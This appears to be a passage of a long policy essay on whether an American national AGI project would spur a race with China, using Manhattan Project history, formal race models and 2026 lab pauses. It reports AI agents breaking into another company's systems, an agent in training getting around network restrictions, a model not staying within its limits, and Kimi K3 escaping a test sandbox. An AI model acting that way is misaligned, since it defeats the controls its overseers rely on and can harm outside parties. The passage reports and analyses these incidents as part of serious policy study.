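In March 2025 Chinese officials announced a state-guided venture capital fund that is meant to raise about one trillion yuan, or $138 billion. This is large, but the fund is supposed to raise the money over 20 years and invest it in several technologies. (Xi also mentioned a trillion yuan in Shanghai, but he was describing the size of China's AI industry.)

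The fund would invest an average of 50 billion yuan a year, or about $7 billion. American private investors put about 40 times as much into AI in 2025. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP in its most expensive year. The same share of China's GDP, which is roughly 140 trillion yuan, would be 560 billion yuan. Even if the fund spent everything on AGI, its annual spending would be less than a tenth of that.

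Besides the fund, the state-owned Bank of China has promised the AI industry another trillion yuan in financing over five years, or 200 billion a year. Together they come to 250 billion yuan a year. As a share of GDP, that is less than half of the Manhattan Project's peak, and much of it is loans that ordinary businesses will have to repay.

The drive for domestic chips is a better sign of long-term ambition. *La strategia cinese per l'IA* (Miele, 2026) lists three rounds of the state chip fund: $20 billion in 2014, $29.5 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024. In April 2025 Xi called for a national mobilisation to make China's AI "independent and controllable". On a visit to a technology park near Beijing in February 2026, he praised the state's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, Enikos reports. A national AGI project would need that ability. But China would also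 need its own chips for AI Plus, for its army and for protection against American sanctions, so the chip drive does not show whether it is pursuing AGI.

Chinese announcements can also mislead. In September 2025 Huawei promised a cluster of more than 520,000 new AI chips for 2026. Transformer's *Don’t fall for China’s chip propaganda* cites an estimate that China's main memory maker could supply memory for only about 300,000 chips of an older type. The article suggests that Beijing was exaggerating its independence to persuade Washington to sell it better chips. If so, American officials could mistake a bargaining tactic for preparation for a race.

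### Could a project be secret?

There is no public sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, but the original was secret. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how easily China could hide such a project. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 percent probability that one exists, and thinks it would have a 30 percent chance of leaving no public trace. After a search finds nothing, the probability that it exists falls to about 3 percent (0.03 ÷ 0.93). If the chance of leaving no trace is 80 percent, that probability falls only to about 8 percent.

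The larger a secret Chinese project is, the harder it would be to hide. One with the equivalent of a million H100 chips would take more than a third of the 2.7 million that ChinaTalk estimates China has, and Chinese companies, which are already short of chips, would notice the loss. A project with 100,000 chips would use less than 4 percent of the total and would be much easier to hide. So a large secret project is unlikely at present, but a small research group working on AGI for the state is quite possible. Secrecy will become easier as China makes more of its own chips.

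### Beijing's refusal to slow down

Chinese leaders do want to catch up, and in September 2026 they rejected an American appeal for restraint, an essay by Amodei calling for the AI industry to slow down. He wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation, but he also wanted Washington to keep advanced chips out of China and preserve the American lead.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's proposal to curb Chinese AI "fearmongering", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry called it "further proof" that the United States wanted to dominate AI. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as White House policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed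 out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

China's refusal to agree to a slowdown is weak evidence that it is racing to AGI, since any trailing country would object to a slowdown that kept it behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked how Beijing would see cooperation on safety if Washington also withheld chips. Engineers at Chinese labs gave another reason, telling Mint that the dangers seemed distant because their models were still months behind.

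China's security officials nevertheless think of AI in terms of rivalry. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI a new arena of competition between great powers in a published article. He warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software flaws on a large scale and attack Chinese infrastructure. In November an article in Qiushi, the party's theoretical journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, though jacquesthibs notes that it did not call for a slowdown.

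### Why pay to go first?

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2024 that China is a fast follower, with little reason to pay for inventing what it can copy within months. In his account, American companies pay for all the experiments, including the failures, and China can wait to see which ones work. Its labs then reproduce the results more cheaply through distillation, published research and hired experts, and the government can spend its money on applications.

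Gwern relied partly on the physicist Steve Hsu, who had talked to investors and technologists in Beijing. But Hsu himself described national plans for chips and data centres and a general confidence that China would stay close to the Americans. Even a fast follower has to spend heavily on the chips and skilled people it needs to copy the leader.

A simple comparison of costs shows when following stops making sense. Let *K* be the extra cost of going first. Let *v* be what China loses for each month it is behind, *L* the number of months, *p* the chance that the leader uses its advantage to dominate China, and *D* the damage if that happens. Following is cheaper as long as

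*K* > *vL* + *pD*

The table uses invented values of $80 billion for *K*, $5 billion a month for *v* and $1,000 billion for *D*. The longer lags are those the Institute for Progress's figures imply if China loses only distillation, and if it loses both distillation and its American chips.

| Situation | Lag (*L*) | Chance of domination (*p*) | Cost of following | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
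| Copying works | 7 months | 0% | $35 billion | Follow |
| Distillation stops | 13 months | 0% | $65 billion | Follow |
| American chips are cut off too | 18 months | 0% | $90 billion | Go first |
| Copying works, some fear of domination | 7 months | 10% | $135 billion | Go first |

With a seven-month lag, China should switch from copying to racing once it thinks the chance of domination is above 4.5 percent. The exact threshold isn't meaningful because the inputs are invented. But even a small perceived chance of a very large loss can outweigh all the savings from copying, so Chinese leaders could decide to race for AGI without being convinced that it brings a decisive advantage.

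Three developments could therefore end the fast-follower strategy. American labs could block distillation or keep their best models to themselves. AI could begin to speed up its own development, which would make each month of lag a greater disadvantage. Or Beijing could conclude that Washington intended to use AGI against it. A closed national project would cut off China's access to the best American models and might also lead Beijing to that conclusion.

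Export controls make following less attractive to China by lengthening the lag, but they also raise *K*, because China can't easily go first without enough good chips. Beijing might decide to race and still be unable to for years.

### How an American project could start the race

Political scientists call this kind of trap a security dilemma, a term that John Herz introduced in 1950. One state takes precautions that look like a threat to another. The second state arms in response, which seems to confirm the first state's fears.

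A race for AGI could begin with Washington launching a project because it fears that China will get there first. American officials may see the project as defensive, but Chinese officials can't check their intentions, and they have heard Trump declare that the winner will dominate. They prepare for the worst by pooling their companies' chips, stealing models or planning sabotage. American intelligence agencies notice the preparations and report that China is racing after all, so Washington speeds up. Both countries are then in more danger than before, even if neither wanted to attack the other.

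In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending and when weapons for attack and defence look alike. AI clearly meets the second condition, because a model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for hackers. It meets the first if AGI gives its owner a decisive advantage, which is disputed.

A smaller version of this has already happened. In 2026, Anthropic released Mythos, a model that finds security flaws automatically. Mint reports that the release alarmed Beijing, which pushed Chinese companies to match it. Zhipu claimed in August that it had matched Mythos. This happened without an American government project, so a powerful product from a private company can also set off a Chinese response.

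Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, spent two weeks in China and asked people there what would make the Chinese government take AGI more seriously. Most said they didn't know. One suggestion was that a prominent American state project would do it fastest, especially if its declared aim was American dominance. Todd concluded that calls for a Manhattan Project could defeat their own purpose, and that any such project would need much stricter export controls alongside it.

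This is very weak evidence, because it comes from one visitor's notes on private conversations, and there is no sign that anyone he met could speak for the leadership. The main answer was "don't know", and Chinese people who dislike the idea of an American project have a reason to predict that it would backfire. The notes also predate Beijing's reaction to Mythos. They make the security dilemma only a little more credible.

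The estimates in the earlier sections give Todd's warning some support. Merging the five leading American labs would add almost six months to the American lead. If the merger provoked China into pooling all its chips, and its largest developer had previously held a quarter of them, China would gain about 6.5 months, leaving the American lead slightly smaller than before the merger. Both gains are upper limits, since neither country could easily combine all its chips.

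### Are American hawks creating the race they fear?

Critics of the commission's 2024 proposal say that American hawks are manufacturing an arms race with a country that isn't racing for AGI. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe the race to AGI as a contest between American companies that use the fear of a Chinese AGI to resist regulation.

The critics are right that the hawks have not shown that China has a national AGI project. But American talk didn't create China's ambitions in AI. China set up its state chip fund in 2014 and published its national AI plan in 2017, well before the export controls of 2022. It did not visibly start its own project when the commission called for an American one, or when Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project a year later. Beijing seems able to ignore American slogans, but a closed programme that took over the labs and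 their chips would be much harder to ignore.

Even a real project might also change less than the critics expect. If Beijing already regards American labs as instruments of the state, as the commerce ministry's reply to Amodei suggests, then formally taking them over would do little to change its view. The danger would come mainly from the project's purpose and secrecy. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends that such a project plan from the start how to use its lead without violence and without threatening other countries' sovereignty, though she admits this may be impossible. She also wants the project to develop ways of verifying international limits on AI, so that it could stop racing if necessary.

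If the Chinese government secretly wants dominance, as the hawks believe, it would use the delay from American restraint to catch up. The security dilemma is therefore an argument for restraint only if Beijing mainly wants to avoid being dominated. China's public documents fit that motive better than they fit a plan to reach AGI first.

### The German bomb

The original Manhattan Project began as a race against a rival that soon dropped out. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Germany had the physicist Werner Heisenberg, access to uranium from occupied Czechoslovakia and, from 1940, a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors use. Scientists who had fled Hitler knew their former colleagues' abilities and had good reason to be afraid.

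In the spring of 1942, American science officials thought Germany might be a year ahead in developing an atomic bomb. James Conant, one of the leaders of the American effort, warned that a three-month delay could be fatal. The Americans therefore moved towards large-scale production by several methods before they knew which would work. That June, the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the German armaments minister. Speer concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. Germany continued with a small research programme on reactors and eventually spent roughly a thousandth of what the Manhattan Project did.

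The Allies did not know this, and the fear of losing made them accept dangers they might otherwise have refused. The physicist Arthur Compton planned to build the first nuclear reactor in a forest outside Chicago, but when a labour dispute delayed work there, he let Enrico Fermi build it in the middle of the city, under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. It had no radiation shield and no cooling system. Compton did not ask the university's president for permission because he expected a refusal. Fermi had calculated carefully that he could control the reaction, and he had emergency rods and men with buckets of liquid ready to stop it. The experiment on December 2, 1942, went well.

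Fear of Germany made the project's scientists more willing to risk an accident in one city, but they still limited the risks they would take with everyone's lives. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton later wrote that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The work went ahead after Hans Bethe's calculations showed that such a fire was extremely unlikely.

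In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team in Strasbourg captured German scientific papers showing that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterwards because his reason for working there was gone, but almost everyone else stayed. Work continued at the same pace after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States used the bombs against Japan, which was also far from having one.

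The Allies' mistake about Germany was reasonable given what they could see. American officials know far more about China's AI industry than their predecessors knew about German physics, because Chinese companies sell their models and often publish how they made them. If the American government ran a secret project and China copied it, much of that openness would disappear.

The Manhattan Project also spurred a different rival, the Soviet Union, which had only a modest bomb programme during the war. Two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin gave the programme a special committee and almost unlimited resources. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

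## Does racing make developers less careful?

Racing probably does make developers less careful. How much less careful they become depends on the size of the lead, how badly each side wants to stop the other, and how long good precautions take. Testing a model and publishing the results takes a leading developer days, but stopping to fix a serious fault could take months. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training anyway, though only after something had gone wrong.

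### A race that careless teams can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first AI, which they expect to be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

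A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses an enmity of at least 1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the slogan as a warning.

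The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by a gap Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also roughly what it can expect to get. Overtaking pays only if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*

This simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, because a disaster would hurt it too, but if it goes above Δ/*e* the follower will undercut it. So the leader chooses

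*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*)

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 40 percent. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

One unit of capability equals the advantage a team gains by dropping all its precautions, so a lead of 0.3 offsets 30 percent of the advantage a team gives up by taking full precautions. Gaps in capability can therefore be expressed in months. The table assumes an American lead of seven months.

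| Time that full precautions would take | Gap (Δ) | Chance of disaster at *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster at *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | over 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 14 months | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 23 months | 0.3 | 70% | 40% |

Nobody knows how long full precautions would take, and people who disagree about racing often disagree about this without saying so. Someone who expects safety work to take six months can be relaxed about a race that alarms someone who expects it to take two years.

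The formula gives some support to both sides. A longer lead makes the leader safer, which supports export controls and argues against letting China catch up. But hostile measures can raise enmity. If a policy increased the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

The figure of 70 percent rests on the extreme assumption that an AI built without precautions always ends in disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts the chance of catastrophe for a country that races at 15 percent. If that is the danger from taking no precautions at all, the chance of disaster with a gap of 0.3 is only 10.5 percent (0.7 × 15). But the teams are also less careful when the technology is less dangerous. Even when enmity falls to 0.5, the follower has so little to fear from recklessness that it would drop every precaution to win. The leader can then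 be only as careful as its lead allows, so its safety is 0.3, down from 0.6 when disaster was certain without precautions, and the chance of disaster stays at 10.5 percent.

### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and his co-authors also asked what happens when there are more teams and when teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. With *n* teams that know no team's capability, not even their own, each chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a limit of 1. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), with the same limit. When every team knows all the capabilities, the earlier formula applies to the gap between the best two teams. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster for μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

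| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

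Surprisingly, giving teams more information can make disaster more likely. A team that learns it has a close rival cuts its precautions, while a team that knows nothing has less reason to take risks. But more information sometimes lowers the risk. For two teams with μ and *e* both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent if each knows only its own capability and 67 percent if both know everything.

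American and Chinese developers now have a fairly good idea of each other's capabilities, but a secret national project would leave them closer to knowing only their own. If enmity is high, that could make the race a little safer, but as Armstrong and colleagues point out, secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

"Racing to the Precipice" recommends merging teams, which a national project would do. In its model, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with five American labs, one Chinese developer, μ = 2, an enmity of 0.5 and full information. Merging the American labs cuts the chance to 23 percent if enmity stays the same, but only to 42 percent if the merger alarms China and enmity rises to 1. The calculation unrealistically gives every pair of teams the same enmity, but it shows that a hostile national project could lose much of the safety benefit of merging.

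### Later models that disagree

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its "decisiveness" parameter, *m*, sets how reliably the higher score wins. A team whose score is 0.3 higher wins 57 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 86 percent when *m* is 6 and 95 percent when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the result is again min(1, Δ/*e*).

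Luck makes cutting corners less attractive. When two teams are level, a small cut in safety of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by *m*ε/4, and each unit of that chance is worth *es*. The cut also lowers the team's payoff by ε in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *esm*/4 equals ½, which gives *s* = 2/(*em*), again capped at 1. At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is then 80 percent when *m* is 10 and 50 percent when *m* is 4. When *m* is 2 or less, both teams take full precautions, whereas without luck they would take none.

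Luck also affects whether open knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' example, openness is more dangerous when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is lower. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when US officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. An accurate count might have prevented some of that build-up, although the example concerns how many weapons a country builds, not how carefully it builds them.

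A race can become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and extra effort had no predictable reward. By 1942 the Americans could forecast roughly how long the work would take, and they spent accordingly. AI developers already know that more compute tends to produce better models, which suggests the AI race is fairly decisive. But nobody knows how much compute AGI needs, so the outcome of the whole race is harder to predict than the quality of the next model.

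In both of these models, teams choose their level of safety once. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, instead lets two states learn over time and decide at each stage whether to use a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate or the state that is behind (the follower) is weak, the follower waits unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If enmity is high and the follower is capable, it gambles on an unsafe version because that is its only chance of winning, and the shared risk falls when it catches up. In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a tie is always the most dangerous case.

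China is a capable competitor, six to nine months behind the United States. If its leaders feared American domination enough, a somewhat longer American lead could make them more reckless, and only a very long one would make them give up. This weakens the case for assuming that every extra month of lead improves safety.

An experiment with human players gives limited support to the idea that racing makes developers less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and that players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, and the players were not running companies or risking a real catastrophe.

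Other models allow more restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two firms that can change speed at any moment and face a shared risk once their AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle. When the hazard is low, the firms race and can't sustain a joint slowdown. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster safety progress, greater concern for the future and a higher hazard all favour holding back. The effect of the hazard fits the 15 percent version of Armstrong's model, in which a smaller danger made the teams less careful. Firms are most tempted to race when each thinks disaster is unlikely, so if they underestimate the danger, they could race into it.

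### Tests are cheap and delay is not

A common reply to all these models is that safety costs too little to affect the race. Scott Alexander makes this case in Astral Codex Ten, using prices from 2025. He looked at SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and a federal proposal by Dean Ball. These would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models can attack infrastructure or help make biological weapons. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that ran such tests, at about $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more it would cost to train a model like GPT-6.

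People at AI labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a figure of 1 percent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 percent for later requirements, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With that 2 percent added, an American developer that could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large.

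The earlier formula for turning compute into months, with effective compute growing 13-fold a year, converts these costs into lost lead.

| Precaution | American lead it would use up |
|---|---|
| Tests and disclosure, at 1% of training cost | 1.4 days |
| Audits and chip-location checks as well, at 2% | 3 days |
| Rules that add 10% to training cost | 2 weeks |
| Safety research taking 25% of compute instead of 5% | 5 weeks |
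| A three-month investigation | Up to 3 months |
| A 12-month delay | Up to 12 months |

The entries for delays are upper limits because a company that stops one training run still gets new chips and can continue other research. A year's delay could still use up the whole American lead, while Alexander's rules would shorten it by less than a week. He is right about those rules. But a test protects people only if the company is willing to stop when the result is bad, and he didn't estimate how much time would be lost by stopping.

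*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models why companies might refuse to stop. In the model, three labs go from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If they race, they take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same pace for all three to maximise their combined payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared delay of at most 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent.

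The difference comes from who gains and who pays. A lab that slows down bears the full cost of arriving late and may lose a commercial prize to a rival, but it counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. In Gan's terms, a racing lab needs a month of delay to be worth 8.3 percent, made up as follows:

0.25% for the cost of waiting + 0.5% for harm that falls on others + 7.5% for the prize

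The common rule requires only 0.25 percent. If the chance of catastrophe were about 75 percent, the racing lab would refuse a month's delay unless the same delay at all three labs would cut that chance to below about 73 percent. Under the common rule, a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough to justify the delay.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and he set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. His calculation therefore can't show that real labs race this hard, but it does show that impatience and harm to others are not enough to explain such a fast race, and that the prize for coming first has to account for most of the speed.

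One of Gan's results supports Alexander's side. If every lab spent 25 percent of its compute on safety research instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe in the model's race would fall from 75 to 54 percent. By the formula above, this would shorten the US lead by about five weeks, a loss the United States could absorb. But when Gan makes safety research more productive, labs in the model respond by speeding up, which cancels about a quarter to a third of the gain.

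Gan and Armstrong also reach different conclusions about openness. In Gan's model, if every lab published its discoveries immediately, no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Armstrong's teams learn how close their rivals are but keep their discoveries to themselves, so they still compete. Real labs publish late and leave things out, and Gan does not model foreign rivals, who would also read what the labs publish.

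### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's safety policy now resembles Armstrong's formula. The company used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but a new version of the policy, in force since February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This condition makes its safety depend on Δ. The competitor could be another American company, and the gaps between American companies are often much smaller than the gap with China.

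Yet six months later, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some work. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

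OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around its network restrictions. The company paused training and most other work in which its most capable models use tools, and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

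These pauses count against the harshest version of the theory, Armstrong's model, in which a company with a rival close behind takes almost no precautions. OpenAI and Anthropic compete closely, yet both stopped. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* offers a better explanation, since an incident that makes the hazard look higher gives each company more reason to hold back. The two companies also announced their August pauses less than two weeks apart, so neither had long to pull ahead while the other was paused. The models also leave out investigations, lawsuits and customers. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that ignores its limits, so making an agent safer can also make it a better product.

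The pauses are weaker evidence that companies will be careful before an accident. They came after failures, covered only some of the work, and lasted as long as the company chose. Outsiders also can't count the times a company saw a warning and carried on. A company that pauses for two weeks when China is more than six months behind has not yet had to choose between safety and staying ahead. By late November the American lead had, if anything, grown.

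Meta is a different case because it was trying to catch up. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). If that was the real reason, at least one trailing developer did not compromise safety to catch up. But this is Meta's own account, and Zuckerberg gave it while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

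### China as an argument against regulation

Companies can't easily solve this problem alone. Within one country, the usual answer is regulation, because a rule that binds every American lab lets each take precautions without falling behind the others. Rendall and colleagues observe that this is much harder between countries, where no government has authority over all the competitors. They also point out that the Trump administration has used foreign competition as an argument against regulation at home, in its AI Action Plan and since. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump rejected it and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

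The White House accord that followed left the pace of development to the companies. Gan expects the accord's audits to reduce risk somewhat if they lead to more safety work. But Gan doesn't expect them to slow the race, because each lab would gain as much from speeding up as before.

The case for rejecting a rule because of China depends on how much of the US lead the rule would use up. The argument is serious when the rule is a long pause by the United States alone. A 12-month halt could put China in front, and some proposals for a joint slowdown exist for that reason. The argument is very weak against testing, disclosure and audits, which would use up about three days of a lead of six to nine months. Alexander thinks such rules might even lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect their model weights, which helps guard against Chinese spies as well as AI systems escaping,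 and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle.

Alexander also compares safety rules with chip sales. In 2025, Nvidia was lobbying to sell China more powerful chips. He cites an Institute for Progress estimate that such sales could shrink the American advantage in compute from at least tenfold to about twofold. By the same formula, that would shorten the US lead by about 7.5 months, roughly 80 times as much as the safety rules would. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed safety regulation because of China but questioned the chip controls.

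A government-run race would make outside regulation harder still. At present, the federal government could order every American lab to stop and investigate a fault, and it would have no product of its own to protect. If officials ran the project, they would have to delay their own work while believing that China was about to win.

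## Is the country in front also the one most likely to be safe?

The United States is probably the country most likely to be safe at present, but because of its labs' practices rather than its lead. The leading American labs test their models more thoroughly than Chinese labs appear to, and publish much more about the results. A lead makes a country safer only if it is long enough to allow a delay and the country is willing to use that time. The American lead of six to nine months would allow one short pause. The leading labs also had the first serious accidents reported so far.

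### A lead is time to spend

In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the main argument that winning and safety go together. He expects the greatest danger during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems could improve faster than people can check them. The leader might then need to stop for six months, or move much of its compute from making models more capable to making them controllable, which he calls "cashing in" part of the lead. A country with a rival close behind would be afraid to do either. He says a lead of two years instead of two months "could easily make all the difference".

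The argument is that a developer can choose to be careful only if it has time. It doesn't assume that Americans are more responsible than Chinese people. The argument works only if the lead is real, the leader knows how long it is, rivals can't close it by theft, and the leader chooses to use the time to be careful.

Aschenbrenner's figures don't fit the present race well. The six-month delay he mentions would use up all but two weeks of a 6.5-month lead. He considers a healthy lead to be about two years, which is longer than the Institute for Progress's numbers would give the United States even if China lost all its American chips. His argument is a good reason to want a longer lead, but it offers little assurance about the current one.

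### What 6.5 months can pay for

Suppose the United States is 6.5 months ahead, finds a serious fault in its newest model and stops for three months to investigate. If China keeps up its usual pace, the lead shrinks to 3.5 months. The remaining lead might be a little longer, because Chinese labs get part of their speed from copying American models, and they would have less to copy as they caught up.

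| Situation | US lead when the pause starts | Length of pause | Position when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 6.5 months | 3 months | US 3.5 months ahead |
| China steals the weights that day | 0 | 3 months | China 1.8 months ahead |
| AI makes all research five times as fast, but not the investigation | 1.3 months | 3 months | China 1.7 months ahead |
| AI makes the investigation five times as fast too | 1.3 months | 0.6 months | US 0.7 months ahead |

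The theft row is based on the same assumption as the earlier example of stolen weights, that a chip shortage holds China to 60 percent of the American pace after the theft. Even at that speed, China would pull ahead while the Americans were investigating.

Faster research shortens the American lead even if China steals nothing. If AI made research five times as fast in both countries at once, China would need only 1.3 months, instead of 6.5, to reach the present American level. If the United States stopped for three months, it would then be 1.7 months behind, a gap equal to 8.5 months of research at today's speed.

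This result depends on both countries speeding up together, for example because both use the same commercially available model for their research. If each country speeds up only when its own models are good enough, the United States speeds up 6.5 months earlier and its lead stays at 6.5 months. By the time China speeds up, the gap in ability has grown to 32.5 months of progress at today's pace. A leader that keeps its best research models in-house therefore has more time to be careful, but outsiders have less chance to test them.

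AI could also shorten the investigation, but people would have to check some of the work. Let *h* be the share of a three-month investigation that only people can do. If AI does the rest five times as fast, the investigation takes 3*h* + 3(1 − *h*)/5 months, which fits inside a 1.3-month lead only if *h* is below about 29 percent. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that making AI research 30 times as fast could require 30 times as many hours of human review. She would set a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the work.

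### Knowing the lead, guarding it and using it

A country that is unsure of its lead can safely pause only for as long as the lowest plausible estimate of that lead. If officials think they are four to nine months ahead and refuse to risk falling behind, they can pause for only four months, even if the true lead is nine. They may also hear exaggerated reports of China's progress, because developers who want to go faster have a reason to make China look close. Hastings-Woodhouse would put the analysts who track China in a separate body from the people building AGI.

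A lab that shares a model with contractors has to rely on their security as well as its own. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) describes a report that outsiders got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model within days of its limited release in April. Anthropic said it was investigating whether they had come in through a contractor's systems. Using a model without permission is much less serious than copying its weights.

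Leading companies have also become less willing to promise to pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped their pledges to pause alone, in some cases because competitors might not pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have since paused some work after accidents. In 2026 both also endorsed having the option of a general slowdown, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify, which would not require the leader to give up any of its lead.

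### Meeting the danger first

The leader also meets new dangers before anyone has experience of them, and its competitors can learn from its accidents. In 1952 Britain's de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, and investigators found that repeated changes in cabin pressure had weakened the metal until it cracked. Boeing could study those findings before its own jet airliner, the 707, began carrying passengers in 1958.

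Some people in China think AI will follow the same pattern. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke quotes Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, who wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to run into the risks that worry American companies. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks". Thorbecke thinks speeding up would be a mistake for both countries.

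Xu's remark already looks out of date. The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* cites researchers who say Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of a sandbox, a sealed testing environment, during a British cybersecurity evaluation. Chinese models are now good enough to have some of the same accidents, so a follower six to nine months behind doesn't have long to learn from the leader's mistakes, and can do so only if the leader makes them public.

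### The accidents of 2026

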